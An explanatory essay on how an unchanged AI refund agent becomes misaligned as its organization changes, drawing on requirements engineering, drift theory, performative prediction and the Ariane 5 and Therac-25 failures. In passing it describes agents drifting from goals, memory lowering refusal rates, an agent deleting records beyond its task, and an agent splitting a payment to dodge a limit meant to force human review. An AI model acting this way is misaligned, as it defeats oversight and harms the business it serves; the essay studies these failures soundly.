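# When an unchanged AI agent becomes misaligned because the organization around it changes

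## What it means for an unchanged agent to become misaligned

An AI agent is a language model connected to tools, so it can look things up, send messages or move money as well as write text. An organization tests an agent, approves it and puts it to work, but then keeps changing. Managers rewrite rules, suppliers come and go, engineers grant and revoke access, and staff get used to the agent. As a result, an agent that has not changed since its approval can start to harm the organization it used to serve.

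Suppose a shop that sells by post uses an agent for refunds. When a customer writes that a parcel never came, the agent checks the order record. If the record lists the parcel as not delivered, the agent drafts a payment and a short reply. It passes every other claim to the staff. The payment system rejects any sum above a limit, so the agent pays only small claims, and a human reviews each payment before the money leaves. The agent starts every claim afresh and keeps no notes. This arrangement is sensible because people who received nothing get their money back quickly and the reviewer catches the occasional mistake. It is also realistic. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026), in *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems*, a study for the Australian government, mention a customer-service agent at the radio company SiriusXM that has authority to give refunds.

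### Where the agent ends and its environment begins

People who build agents disagree about what the word covers. Reid and colleagues count three parts: the model, a "harness" that runs the loop of planning, acting and looking at the result, and a "scaffold" of extra software for tools and memory. Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, means the model and its harness working together. A narrow definition is useful for the refund case, so here the agent is the language model, its prompt (the standing instructions) and the software that lets it act through tools. The order database, the payment system and the review queue are not part of the agent.

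*Toward User-Conditioned Evaluation of Personal LLM Agents under Temporal Interventions* (Qian, Yu and colleagues, 2026) defines the agent much more broadly. Its personal agent consists of a core model, external tools, memory, learned skills and policy constraints, and the other components can change while the model stays frozen. This definition suits the paper's purpose of testing how a change in one component spreads to the others. It would be awkward for the shop, because if the payment system were part of the agent, raising the payment limit would change the agent. Almost anything an organization did would then change its agent.

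An agent's environment has to include everything the agent acts in and depends on: tools, data, permissions, rules, people and other systems. *Hard Choices in Artificial Intelligence* (2021) defines the environment as the domain that an agent perceives through sensors and acts on in pursuit of a goal. That definition covers the order record and the payment system but arguably leaves out the reviewer, since the refund agent has no tool that shows whether anyone reads its payments. The good results still depend on the reviewer as much as on the database.

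A permission is what the surrounding systems let the agent do, regardless of what anyone has told it that it may do. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), guidance that the Australian Signals Directorate wrote with American, British, Canadian and New Zealand agencies, illustrates the difference with a hypothetical case. An organization gives an agent broad write access so that it can install security patches. An insider who isn't in the privileged IT group asks it to install a patch and also clean up the firewall logs. The agent does both because its permissions allow both. In the shop, the payment limit is a permission, and the agent's prompt doesn't mention it.

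Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues (2026), in *Deployment-Relevant Alignment Cannot Be Inferred from Model-Level Evaluation Alone*, put the dependence on surroundings into a formula. They write deployed behaviour as B = f(M, S, C), where M is the model's weights (the numbers fixed by training), S is the scaffolding of prompt, memory, retrieval, interface and tools, and C is the context of users, tasks and oversight. Their illustration is a pair of medical advice systems with identical weights. One passes a question about a drug interaction straight to the model. The other makes the model ask about history, medicines and allergies before it commits to an answer. The two behave differently, and no test of M alone could reveal it. In their notation, an unchanged agent is one where M stays fixed along with the prompt and memory inside S, while the tools, the retrieved data and C are free to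 move. (Their medical pair differs in the wrapper around the model, so on the tighter boundary it is really a comparison of two agents.)

### What the agent tries to do and what results

In the narrow sense usually called intent alignment, an agent is aligned if it is trying to do what the people it serves want, whether or not it succeeds. A refund agent that pays a dishonest customer because the order record is wrong can be fully aligned in this sense. Reid and colleagues use words like "planning" for a pattern in the output that people would call planning if a human produced it. "Trying" can be read the same way, without implying an inner life.

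Other definitions are broader or use different criteria. In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, Thorstad (2026) finds that some philosophers treat misalignment as a property of goals and others as a property of behaviour. Richard Ngo and Adam Bales call a goal misaligned if it is undesirable from a human perspective. Joe Carlsmith counts unintended behaviour as misaligned only when it comes from a problem with the system's objectives.

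Suppose the refund agent pays a customer who has received the parcel, because the delivery flag no longer means what it used to. The payment is unintended. Whether it counts as misaligned on Carlsmith's definition depends on which objective the agent had all along, to pay people who received nothing or to pay whenever two particular words appear in a field. While the flag was accurate, both objectives led to the same payments, so the shop could not tell them apart from ordinary claims. Thorstad describes a laboratory version of the same ambiguity, in which researchers trained a simple agent to open chests with keys. The agent also picked up the goal of collecting keys, and where keys were plentiful it collected them and ignored the chests. Thorstad doubts that one can learn much from such cases about capable language models, which can explain why hoarding keys is a mistake. That objection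 is fair for keys, but it applies less to the refund agent, because nothing in the order record would make even a very capable model suspicious.

Results are separate from intentions and also need careful assessment. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* defines an outcome as the final state of the environment. A flight-booking agent may say that it has booked a flight, but the outcome is whether the reservation exists in the database. The same guide describes a test for a support agent handling a refund. The grader checks that the agent verified the customer's identity, kept the refund under a ceiling, sent a confirmation and consulted the policy, and that the system now lists the ticket as resolved and the refund as processed. The mistaken payment would pass every one of those checks, because they compare the agent's words with the shop's records, and nobody has checked whether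 those records match what happened at the customer's door.

### Four routes by which the surroundings move

The workflow can change, meaning the order of steps and the rules that govern them. In the shop, someone switches the payment queue to automatic, so that drafts now go straight to the bank, or management decides to replace lost parcels instead of refunding them and nobody edits the prompt. Some workflow changes cause visible errors. Qian and colleagues imagine a reimbursement agent whose reporting tool renames one of its fields. For a user with little stored in the system, the agent may hit an error and stop, so somebody can see that something is wrong. The refund agent gets no error and keeps producing well-formed drafts.

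The refund agent's permissions can widen if the finance team raises the limit on an account the agent happens to share. A large claim that the payment system would once have rejected then goes through. A permission can also become dangerous without changing. The Australian Signals Directorate guidance describes a hypothetical procurement agent with broad access to finance systems, email and contracts, which its owners checked only when they first deployed it. Over time, other agents come to trust its outputs. Then an attacker breaks into a minor tool in its workflow and gains the power to alter contracts and approve payments. The agent's access stays the same throughout, but more comes to depend on it. The example doesn't show how often this happens.

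Upstream data, which an agent reads but other people or systems produce, can change in meaning. For example, the shop hires a new courier whose drivers enter "not delivered" for any parcel they leave with a neighbour. Reid and colleagues call this semantic divergence, where two organizations use the same field names, status flags or units to mean different things. A format check won't catch it because the flag is still valid.

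Users also change their habits. After months of correct payments, the reviewer begins to approve the queue without opening the order records. Reid and colleagues describe how reviewers start to over-trust automated output and stop forming their own view of the case, and how repeated approval requests wear down their attention until they approve by reflex. This can go on for a long time before a bad payment gets through, so a clean record is poor evidence that the review still works.

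In the last route, unlike in most of the others, the agent helps cause the change. *Position* (2026), a paper arguing that deployed reinforcement-learning systems should keep learning, separates changes that a system causes from changes outside its control. A recommender that keeps suggesting the same content alters its users' tastes, whereas markets, seasons and regulations change independently of it. The reviewer's lapse resembles the recommender case, since the reviewer stopped looking because the agent's record was good. Routes also combine. The reviewer's inattention would have done no harm while the codes were accurate, but an attentive reviewer would probably have noticed the new courier's codes within days.

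### What "unchanged" excludes

An agent is unchanged only if its weights, prompt, own code and stored memory are the same before and after. *Improving Environment-Agnostic Agents* (2026) uses a similar but looser standard. Its researchers ran one agent on three quite different sets of tasks with the same code, prompts and initial tools, but let it build new tools during a run. Under the stricter standard, an agent that kept such a tool for later use would have changed.

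An agent is therefore no longer unchanged after a vendor updates its model, even though this may be the change an organization is least likely to notice. If the shop rents its model, the vendor can put a newer one behind the same name while the prompt and tools look just as they did. Editing the prompt also changes the agent, even if the edit adds only one line about being generous to regular customers. The shop needs records to tell these changes from changes in the agent's surroundings. *Agent Calibration under Deployment Change* (2026) treats both a replaced model and an expansion into another business unit as deployment changes, and it requires recorded versions and controlled comparisons before anyone attributes a difference to the model or to the harness.

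People might resist excluding agents whose memory has changed, because an agent can accumulate memory without anyone touching its weights. But *Your Agent May Misevolve* (Shao, Ren and colleagues, 2025) shows that accumulated memory can change how an agent behaves. After a coding agent distilled lessons from three rounds of its own work, its refusal rate on harmful coding requests fell from 99.4% to 54.4% with those lessons in view. The paper also tests leading models of the time on 40 short cases in sales, service, medicine and finance, each with a history of past actions and the feedback they earned. In more than 60% of the cases, the models did whatever had scored well before, at the expense of the user or the business. The researchers wrote these histories by hand, so the figure measures how easily a slanted memory sways a model and gives little indication of how often real memories become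 slanted. In one case, a service agent has learned to associate refunds with happy customers and offers them to people who never asked. In the shop's accounts this could look just like the courier problem, but the cause is inside the agent. An agent whose memory is merely out of date still counts as unchanged, because only the facts have changed.

Goal drift within a long session is the hardest of the four to exclude, because the weights and prompt stay fixed and the pressure often comes from outside. In *Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents*, Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025) gave trading agents a goal in the prompt, such as cutting a portfolio's emissions, and then fed them emails and news that pulled the other way. They measured drift as the fall in the share of the budget invested in stocks that matched the goal, so an agent that went from 80% in a quiet run to 60% under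 pressure would score 0.2. All four models drifted somewhat, though the best held its goal almost perfectly for more than 100,000 tokens (word fragments) in the hardest setting. *Inherited Goal Drift* (2026) found that newer agents largely resist the same sort of pressure, but often adopt the drift when they start from the transcript of a weaker agent that had already strayed. In all these runs, the change is in the text the agent carries forward as a short-term memory. A new session clears that text, and the refund agent gets a new session with every claim.

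A retrieved document is a borderline case between the agent and its environment. The refund agent might look up the shop's returns policy each time it handles a claim. The policy enters the model's input as text, much as the prompt does, so Vishwarupe and colleagues group retrieval with the prompt. The better test is who maintains the document. If the shop's legal team maintains it for everyone's use, it is part of the environment, and a new version is a change in the environment. If the agent's developers maintain it to steer the agent, it is part of the prompt, even though it is stored elsewhere, and if the agent writes it, it is memory.

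The rough check behind these exclusions is to restore the old courier, the old limit and the attentive reviewer, and give the agent the old claims. An unchanged agent will return to its old conduct, allowing for ordinary variation between runs, but one with a new model or a fuller memory may not.

Suppose the refund agent passes that check, but the shop still loses money every week under the new courier. We could say that the agent became misaligned, or that the organization misplaced an agent that stayed the same. Both descriptions fit every payment in the ledger. A manager will call the agent's builder if they blame the agent, or whoever hired the courier if they blame the placement.

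## How a fixed agent goes wrong: the formal accounts

An ordinary program can stop serving its owner even though nobody changes its code, so software engineers faced this problem long before they had language models. *Four dark corners of requirements engineering* (1997), by Pamela Zave and Michael Jackson, who worked together at AT&T Bell Laboratories, gave requirements engineers a way to describe it. The paper separates the result an organization wants from the behaviour of its software, and both of these from the facts about the world that connect them. Zave has since written that, when it comes to requirements, the environment is "the only thing". A shop, for example, uses software only as a means to bring about some result among its customers.

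### Assumptions that carry the result

The requirement, R, is the result the organization wants in the world. The specification, S, is the behaviour that the builders or the prompt prescribe for the agent. The environmental assumptions, K, are the facts about the surroundings that must be true for this behaviour to meet the requirement. Zave and Jackson write this as K, S ⊢ R, where ⊢ ("entails") means that R is true whenever everything in K and S is true.

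Jackson and Zave (1995), in *Deriving Specifications from Requirements*, use the example of a coin-operated turnstile at a zoo. The owner wants nobody to enter without paying, but the software controlling the turnstile can't detect entries. It can only detect coins and pushes on the barrier, and lock or unlock the barrier. Jackson and Zave use the fact that every entry follows a push to turn the owner's wish into a rule the software can follow: pushes must never outnumber coins. Once the last coin is used, the software has to lock the barrier before the next push. Hydraulic damping guarantees at least 750 milliseconds between a push and the entry, and at least 10 more before anyone can push again, so the software has 760 milliseconds to lock the barrier.

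Suppose a mechanic later fits a weaker damper, and visitors can now push twice within half a second. Software that locks the barrier after 700 milliseconds still meets its specification, S, so testing it against S would reveal no fault, but the second visitor gets in without paying.

The refund agent can't observe a doorstep, just as the turnstile software can't observe an entry. Its R is that customers whose parcels never came get their money back and nobody else does. Its S is to draft a payment when the order record reads "not delivered" and to pass every other claim to the staff. The most important part of K is that the record reads "not delivered" only when the parcel did not arrive. When the new courier's drivers start to enter that code for parcels they leave with neighbours, K becomes false. The entailment is still valid, but it no longer guarantees R because one of its premises is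 false. R may still hold for a while by luck, if no customer with a wrongly coded parcel makes a claim.

K is also easy to lose. In *The meaning of requirements*, Jackson (1997) describes a specification as giving the implementer enough to build the machine "without further environment knowledge". Programmers therefore don't have to study couriers, and the finished product can work without containing K in any form. According to *The Meaning of Requirements and Adaptation* (2012), Zave and Jackson regard requirements engineering as complete once a suitable K and S have been found, and the rest is mostly implementation. Someone who reads the refund agent's prompt years later will find S there and probably nothing about how drivers use their codes.

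Easterbrook (2004), in *What are requirements?*, gives an example in which only the place changes. A password lock on the door keeps strangers out of an office, where staff remember their passwords and keep them private. The same lock fails in a care home for the elderly, where residents share passwords because they can't remember their own. Easterbrook recommends writing down such assumptions to record where the system is supposed to work.

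Redesigning an agent can remove one assumption and still leave it dependent on others. *A reference model for requirements engineering* (Godfrey, Berry and Trefler, 2023) gives the example of a traffic light that never shows green in both directions. The light alone can't prevent collisions, since drivers also have to obey it and their brakes have to work. Steel walls that rise on red would remove the need for obedient drivers, but the walls would need electricity. The paper advises engineers to assess how likely each assumption is to fail and how serious the failure would be. If every delivery were photographed, the shop would rely less on the drivers' codes but would have to rely on the photographs too.

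Bennaceur, Rajbahadur and colleagues (2026), in *From Failure to Alignment*, apply the model to systems that learn from data. They say that the relation D, S ⊨ R captures alignment between what people want and what the system does, under stated assumptions D. The same S can satisfy R under D and violate it under different but still admissible conditions, D′. Their test case is a simulated car with a pedestrian detector, which failed to brake in some scenes with children, people crossing from left to right and bad weather. They count such a failure against the system only if the scene lies within its intended range of operation. They treat a failure in extreme fog as a sign that the range was badly defined.

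They describe three kinds of repair, and the shop could try any of them. It could change S by making the agent ask for the courier's scan as well as the code. It could change R by deciding that quick refunds are worth some wrong payments. Or it could state the assumption more narrowly and let the agent handle only orders from couriers whose codes it has checked. The shop could also restore the old K by getting the drivers to use the code properly, which may well be cheapest.

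The specification S is harder to state for a language model than for a turnstile. Bennaceur and colleagues point out that a learned system's specification is often incomplete, because its behaviour comes from training and not from a written description. An agent that meets its specification perfectly is therefore an idealization, but a useful one, because it isolates the harm that remains even when the agent makes no mistakes.

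### From a false assumption to a sum of money

The entailment either holds or fails, but the shop's K was never strictly true, because every courier miscodes a few parcels. The shop needs to know how much K's accuracy has changed and how much harm the change does.

Suppose the shop receives 1,000 claims in a month. The order record reads "not delivered" for 100 of them, and 98 of those parcels really are missing. If we leave out the reviewer for now and treat every draft as a payment, the agent makes 100 payments, 2 of them wrong. Then the shop migrates its orders to a new database. The migration script enters "not delivered" wherever a courier scan is missing from the old data, and makes this the default for new orders. The next month there are again 1,000 claims and 98 missing parcels, but 300 claims are now marked "not delivered". The agent pays all 300 customers, and 202 of the payments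 are wrong. Its precision, the share of its payments that are right, has fallen from 98% to about 33%. At 60 euros each, the wrong payments cost the shop 12,120 euros a month instead of 120.

The agent responds to the mark as it did before. Some of the shop's figures improve, with the agent settling three times as many claims and the staff receiving 700 claims instead of 900. A manager who tracks only speed and workload would think the migration had gone well.

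### The mathematics of shift

Statisticians describe such changes with two variables. X is what the system observes and Y is the correct answer. For the refund agent, X is the mark on the order and Y is whether the shop should pay a refund. The joint distribution P(X, Y) gives the frequency of each combination. It splits into factors in two ways:

P(X, Y) = P(X) P(Y|X) = P(Y) P(X|Y)

P(X) is how often each input occurs, and P(Y|X) is how often each answer is correct for a given input. *Learning Neural Models for Natural Language Processing* (2021) classifies changes by which distribution changes. In covariate shift, P(X) changes and P(Y|X) stays the same. In label shift, P(Y) changes and P(X|Y) stays the same, so the answers occur in new proportions, but each answer still comes with the same mix of inputs. In concept drift, P(Y|X) changes.

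The names for these changes vary widely. *A Survey on Concept Drift Adaptation* (Gama, Žliobaitė and colleagues, 2013) uses "concept drift" for any change in P(X, Y) over time and "real concept drift" for a change in P(Y|X), which is the sense used here. *Binary Quantification and Dataset Shift* (González, Moreo and Sebastiani, 2023) lists eight names for label shift alone.

The table gives four versions of the shop's month, each with 1,000 claims.

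| Month | Claims marked "not delivered" | Refunds that are right | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before any change | 100 | 98 | 98% |
| A storm doubles the losses | 200 | 196 | 98% |
| The migration sets the default mark | 300 | 98 | 33% |
| The shop replaces lost goods instead of refunding | 100 | 0 | 0% |

The storm is a covariate shift. Marked claims are twice as common, but a mark is just as reliable as before, so the agent has more work and does it equally well. Other covariate shifts do harm. Suppose the agent's payments are right 98% of the time for ordinary parcels and 80% of the time for furniture, which passes through several carriers. If furniture grows from 5% of payments to 50%, overall precision falls from about 97% to 89%, even though the correct answer to each kind of claim has not changed.

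The storm could equally be a label shift. If the courier loses twice as many parcels and miscodes delivered ones at the old rate, about 198 claims will carry the mark instead of 200, and a shop couldn't tell the two months apart by counting marks. *Invariance assumptions for class distribution estimation* (2023) argues more generally that, under its assumptions, data alone can't distinguish label shift from covariate shift, so people have to know something about the cause.

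The migration changes both the share of marked claims, P(X), which rises from 10% to 30%, and the chance that a marked claim deserves a refund, P(Y|X), which falls from 98% to 33%. If we instead split the distribution into P(Y) and P(X|Y), and assume that every missing parcel carries the mark, only one factor changes. P(Y) stays at 9.8%, because the courier loses no more parcels than before, while the share of delivered parcels that carry the mark rises from 0.2% to 22%. The second description is closer to what happened, since the script changed how the database records deliveries, not the deliveries themselves. The migration is therefore neither pure covariate shift nor pure label shift, and real changes often fail to fit a single type. Tasche (2026), in *Factorizable joint shift revisited*, notes that critics find these two types insufficient for common tasks, and analyses a joint shift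 that covers both.

### When the inputs look the same

The migration is at least detectable, because anyone who counts marked claims will find three times as many as last month and may ask why.

A new refund rule, by contrast, doesn't show up in the inputs. Suppose management decides to send a replacement for every lost parcel instead of a refund, but nobody edits the agent's prompt. Customers write the same letters, the courier loses the same parcels, and 100 claims carry the mark, of which 98 are true. P(X) is unchanged, but the correct answer to a marked claim is now "replace", so all 100 refunds are wrong. The shop loses less than 6,000 euros, because it owed 98 of those customers a replacement anyway. A monitor that compares this month's inputs with last month's will report no difference, however sensitive it is.

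Gama and colleagues illustrate this with a reader of property news. While she is looking for a flat, articles about houses are relevant to her and articles about holiday homes are not. Once she has bought a house and starts to plan a holiday, the reverse is true, though the newspaper prints the same mix of articles. They say this kind of real concept drift isn't visible in the distribution of inputs, and that methods for handling it typically rely on feedback about whether the predictions were right. *Challenges in Benchmarking Stream Learning Algorithms with Real-world Data* (2020) likewise describes a form of concept shift in which the data before and after are identical except for their labels, so drift detectors that monitor only inputs can't detect it.

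The speed of a change also matters. Gama and colleagues distinguish abrupt changes, such as a chemical plant replacing a sensor with one calibrated differently, from incremental ones, such as a sensor slowly wearing out. The migration and the refund rule are both abrupt, so the shop could in principle compare the weeks before and after a known date. If the courier's drivers picked up the miscoding habit one driver at a time, the shop would have no single date to use for that comparison.

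### A barrier that hid a rare mistake

Permissions call for different arithmetic, since a wider permission may leave both the claims and their correct answers alone. The expected number of harmful events is

harm = runs × rate of dangerous attempts × chance that the attempt is allowed

Suppose that once in 2,000 runs the refund agent tries to delete an order record that looks like a duplicate. Its database account has read-only access, so the database returns an error and the agent carries on with the claim. In 10,000 runs the agent makes about 5 attempts and deletes nothing, because the last factor is zero. Then an engineer gives the account write access so that another program can share it. The last factor is now one, and 10,000 runs produce about 5 deletions.

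Testing before approval would probably have missed this. A trial of 500 runs has about a 78% chance of showing no attempt. A tester who found one would see a single error message in the log of an otherwise normal claim, and could reasonably conclude that the safeguard works.

This case differs from the courier's codes because nobody told the agent to delete records, so each attempt breaks S. The read-only account kept the breach from doing harm. A critic could fairly say that the agent was defective from the start. But the shop's requirement was that order records survive, and they did for as long as K included a database that rejected deletions. The faulty agent and the barrier together met the requirement, so someone who examined either one alone could have misjudged the risk. The Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine, is a real case of a removed barrier.

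The formula also treats the rate of attempts as fixed, which is doubtful. While the account was read-only, every attempt ended in an error. Now some attempts succeed, and the agent continues working with a database that is missing a record, which never happened in testing. The old logs contain no evidence about whether its next actions will be harmless.

### Reviewers who catch less

Reviewers can catch the agent's wrong drafts before they become wrong payments. If the agent makes E errors a month and the reviewers catch a share c of them, then E × (1 − c) get through. Suppose the agent at a busier shop drafts 20 wrong payments a month. Reviewers who catch 90% let 2 through. If they get used to good drafts and their catch rate slips to 50%, they let 10 through, and the shop's losses grow fivefold even though the agent makes no more errors than before.

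When reviewers catch most errors, a small drop in the share of errors they catch can double the losses, because the losses depend on the share they miss. This happens when the share caught falls from 90% to 80%, or from 99% to 98%.

The shop's own records may also mislead it. If it counts the errors that reviewers report, the count drops from 18 a month to 10 as the reviewers' attention fades, so the agent seems to be improving. A manager might respond by reviewing even fewer drafts.

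The migration makes such a lapse far more expensive. With 202 wrong drafts, reviewers who catch 90% let about 20 through, at a cost of roughly 1,200 euros. Those who catch 50% let 101 through, which costs 6,060 euros. A fixed catch rate is an approximation. It understates how many errors careful reviewers catch, and it may overstate how many are caught by reviewers who approve by reflex.

### When the agent's own work shifts the data

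So far the changes have come from the courier, the database, management and the engineers, and the agent has contributed only to the reviewers' fading attention. But Easterbrook observes that delivering a new system inevitably changes the problem it was supposed to solve. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) formalizes this kind of observation. It calls a prediction performative if acting on it influences the outcome it was meant to predict. When developers overlook this effect, it looks like ordinary distribution shift, and they routinely retrain the model.

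In their framework, θ stands for the settings of a system and D(θ) for the distribution of data that arises once that system is in use. The performative risk is the average loss on the data that the system itself brings about:

PR(θ) = E[ℓ(Z; θ)], with Z drawn from D(θ)

Here Z is a case and its correct answer, and ℓ is the system's loss on that case. In ordinary machine learning, D doesn't depend on θ.

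A variant of the refund case shows how this dependence can cause losses. Suppose that some parcels reach customers without a scan, so their records read "not delivered", but almost nobody takes advantage of this. Staff check every marked claim by telephone, which costs 18 euros per claim. In a typical month there are 98 honest claims and 2 false ones, so checking all 100 costs 1,800 euros. Based on those records, using an agent that pays without checking would lose the shop only 2 × 60 = 120 euros a month. The shop approves the agent. Customers gradually learn that it doesn't check claims, and false claims rise from 2 a month to 40. The shop now loses 2,400 euros a month, although the agent's weights and prompt, the courier and the database are the same as on the agent's first day.

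Suppose the shop then recalculates using its latest records. Checking all 138 claims would cost 2,484 euros, more than the 2,400 it loses by paying without checking, so it keeps the agent. Perdomo and colleagues call such a choice performatively stable, meaning it is the best response to the data it produces. But a return to telephone checks would eventually discourage false claims, and the monthly cost would settle at 1,800 euros again. The checks are performatively optimal, meaning they cost least once people have adjusted. *Identifying Predictions That Influence the Future* (2024) states that an optimum never has a higher performative risk than a stable point. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic, 2021) warns that stable solutions can be far from optimal.

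Perdomo and colleagues also give conditions under which repeated retraining reaches a stable point with nearly the lowest possible loss. According to *Incentive-Aware Machine Learning; Robustness, Fairness, Improvement & Causality* (2025), the framework assumes that data respond smoothly to the system, whereas related models start from what people stand to gain. The shop has only two options and its customers react strongly, so it has no guarantee of a good result, and it settles on an arrangement that costs a third more than the best one.

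Nobody retrains an unchanged agent, so the theory's results about retraining matter less for it than the initial jump. The shop approved its agent based on claims from months when staff made telephone calls. Those claims came from a population that knew about the calls, and the agent's arrival replaced it with a different one. The shop can't see this change in advance from historical records, however many it collects.

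### Where drift theory stops short for agents

The standard drift setting needs a correct answer, or label, for each input. In the procedure that Gama and colleagues describe, a model makes a prediction, the true label arrives later, and the developers measure the loss and update the model. Gama and colleagues allow for labels that arrive late or never, and many of the refund agent's labels never arrive. A customer who receives 60 euros by mistake has little reason to report it, whereas a customer who wrongly gets nothing will probably complain. The shop therefore learns about wrongly denied refunds much more reliably than about mistaken refunds, which are the kind of error the migration produces.

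Some of the agent's work may have no single correct label. Several replies to an angry customer can be equally good, and two experienced staff might disagree about when to pass a claim to a supervisor. Gama and colleagues also assume, in their basic formulation, that all misclassifications are equally serious, but deleting an order record is worse than writing a clumsy sentence.

The larger difficulty is that agents choose sequences of actions. Gama and colleagues define a model as a function y = L(X), which takes an input and returns an answer. An agent instead looks up a record, uses what it finds to choose a tool, and takes that tool's output as part of its next input. Most of the inputs in a long task therefore depend on what the agent has already done. A small change at the start, such as a lookup that now returns two records for one parcel, can lead to a series of steps that never occurred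 in testing. Someone who monitors only the incoming claims will miss this, because the claims look the same as before.

Small losses also accumulate over a sequence of steps. If a claim takes ten steps and each has a 99% chance of going right, independently of the others, about 90% of claims will have no errors. At 95% per step, about 60% will. Independence is a crude assumption, since an agent may correct an early mistake, or may build on it and make things worse.

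Judging each step separately does not always show whether a sequence is acceptable. Suppose the payment system rejects anything above 100 euros, and the agent settles a claim for 150 by drafting two payments of 75. The customer is honest and the sum is correct. Each draft is within the limit, so a grader who saw only one would find nothing wrong. But together they defeat the purpose of the limit, which was to make sure that a person handled large claims.

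The requirements model handles this better. The zoo's requirement compares running totals of coins and entries, so nobody has to label an individual push as right or wrong. The shop could likewise require a human decision before any customer receives more than 100 euros in total for one order. But K, S ⊢ R contains no probabilities, so the shop can't use it to estimate whether a doubtful assumption will cost 120 euros a month or 12,120. To do that, the shop would need to know how many of the parcels it paid for had arrived, and it can't get that number from the agent or the order database.

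## What accident investigations show about unchanged software and drifting organizations

Programmers call it software rot when an unaltered program becomes less fit for its job because its surroundings have changed. Many early computer games used the processor's speed as their clock, so they ran too fast on faster machines. Players notice that at once, but the refund shop can't see its mistakes in its own records. The best accounts of such failures come from accident investigators, who examine both the software and the organization around it.

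### Why untouched programs age

Meir Lehman was an engineer who had studied how IBM's programmers worked. In *Programs, life cycles, and laws of software evolution* (1980), he classed programs by their relationship to the environment they run in. Some programs carry out an exact specification, such as placing eight queens on a chessboard so that none attacks another, and will always be correct if they are correct today. Others take over a human activity and become part of the world they deal with. Lehman called these E-type programs, and the refund agent is one. His first law is that people must keep adapting an E-type program, or it will satisfy its users less and less.

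*On the Evolution of Lehman's Laws*, by Godfrey and German, summarizes Lehman's two reasons. Designers can't foresee everything about the environment where a program will run. The program also changes that environment as soon as people start to use it. As Lehman put it, "The moment you install that program, the environment changes." The shop's customers changed the agent's environment when they learned that it paid without checking.

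The evidence for Lehman's eight laws is mixed. Godfrey and German report that critics found their empirical basis weak and that later studies contradict some of them. The doubts centre on the third, fourth and fifth laws, which describe a steady process where each release takes about the same work and adds no more than the one before. Open-source projects often release a version whenever a useful feature is ready, so their releases vary widely. Lehman and his co-authors later explained that they meant "law" as social scientists use the word.

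Lehman's first law has fared better, partly because it is hard to test. His studies counted things such as lines of code and altered files, which measure how much a program changed, not how well it served its users. The law therefore doesn't predict how quickly an unchanged program becomes less useful. A refund agent could work well for ten years if couriers, rules and customers all stayed the same.

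*Software Aging* (Parnas, 1994) describes two causes of aging in programs. The first, "lack of movement", affects programs that stay the same while people come to expect more. A mathematician might object that a program is a mathematical object, so if it is correct today it will be correct in a hundred years. Parnas accepts this but thinks it is irrelevant. A program he wrote in 1960 would still do its job perfectly on the right computer, but nobody would want to use it. The second cause is "ignorant surgery", in which people who don't understand a program's design keep altering it until nobody understands the result.

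An unchanged agent can age only through what Parnas calls "lack of movement", the failure to update software as needs change. "Ignorant surgery", meaning changes made by people who don't understand the original design, can still harm the agent if it is done on the database or the payment system. Parnas's example is also milder than the shop's problem. Users of an outdated program know they are dissatisfied and eventually leave, whereas customers whom the refund agent pays by mistake have no reason to complain.

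### Ariane 5: the same software on a faster rocket

On 4 June 1996, the European rocket Ariane 5 veered off course on its first flight and broke up 39 seconds after main engine ignition began. *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996), the Ariane 501 Inquiry Board's report, traced the loss to the inertial reference system, which measures how the rocket is pointing and moving. The system's design, especially its software, was practically the same as on the older Ariane 4.

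One part of that software aligned the unit before lift-off by working out which way was down and which way was north. On Ariane 4, this function kept running for about 40 seconds into the flight so that, if a countdown stopped at the last moment, the crew could restart it without repeating the alignment, which took 45 minutes or more. This helped once, in 1989. Ariane 5 had a different countdown and didn't need the function, but the engineers kept it, presumably because they didn't want to change software that worked.

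The function calculated a number related to the rocket's horizontal velocity and stored it in a format that can hold nothing above 32,767. Ariane 4 never flew fast enough horizontally in its first 40 seconds to exceed that limit. Ariane 5 built up horizontal velocity five times as quickly, and the number became too large. The software treated this as a fault and shut down its processor, as its specification required. The designers had random hardware failures in mind, where a backup unit can take over. But the backup ran identical software and had failed in the same way a fraction of a second earlier. The main computer then read the failed unit's diagnostic data as flight data and swung the engine nozzles to correct a deviation that had not happened.

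The failed assumption was that horizontal velocity would stay low while the alignment function ran. The engineers had come close to examining it when they identified seven variables that could cause this type of error. They protected four and left the other three unprotected to limit the load on the processor, reasoning that those values were physically limited or had a large safety margin. The board found no evidence that anyone had used trajectory data to check that reasoning. The project partners had also agreed to leave Ariane 5's trajectory out of the unit's specification, so the unit could pass its tests without anyone testing it on that trajectory.

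Of the three systems considered here, this one comes closest to being unchanged. The same kind of unit was still flying on Ariane 4 without this failure, and the board reproduced the whole chain of events by running the software with the actual Ariane 5 trajectory. These facts show quite convincingly that the failure depended on the new surroundings. Even so, the board attributed the failure to specification and design errors in the software. People had also moved the software to a new rocket in a single decision, which is more like copying the refund agent to another business than like a courier's drivers slowly changing their habits.

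The board found that a ground test with simulated signals from the predicted flight would have exposed the fault. It also recommended that engineers list every implicit assumption in the flight software about the values it receives, and check each one against the limits on the equipment's use.

### Therac-25: interlocks that had hidden a fault

The Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine made by Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL), massively overdosed six patients in the United States and Canada between June 1985 and January 1987. No official body investigated the accidents as a whole, so Leveson and Turner (1993), in *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents*, reconstructed them from lawsuits and regulators' files. They say they had to infer much about how AECL developed its software.

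The Therac-25 could treat patients with electrons or with X-rays. The X-ray mode needed a beam about a hundred times as strong, which passed through a target and a filter before it reached the patient. A turntable moved the right equipment into place for each mode. On an earlier model, the Therac-20, independent circuits and mechanical interlocks kept the beam off if something was wrong. AECL left many of these out of the Therac-25 and relied on software checks.

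In March 1986, an operator at a clinic in Tyler, Texas, typed "x" for X-ray when she meant "e" for electron. She moved the cursor up, corrected the letter and returned to the bottom of the screen within about 8 seconds, while the machine was still setting its magnets. The software checked for edits only at the start of that period, so one part kept the X-ray settings while another moved the turntable to the electron position. The screen showed the corrected prescription. The patient should have received 180 rads, but simulations later suggested a dose of 16,500 to 25,000. He died five months after the treatment. In April, the same fault killed another patient at the clinic.

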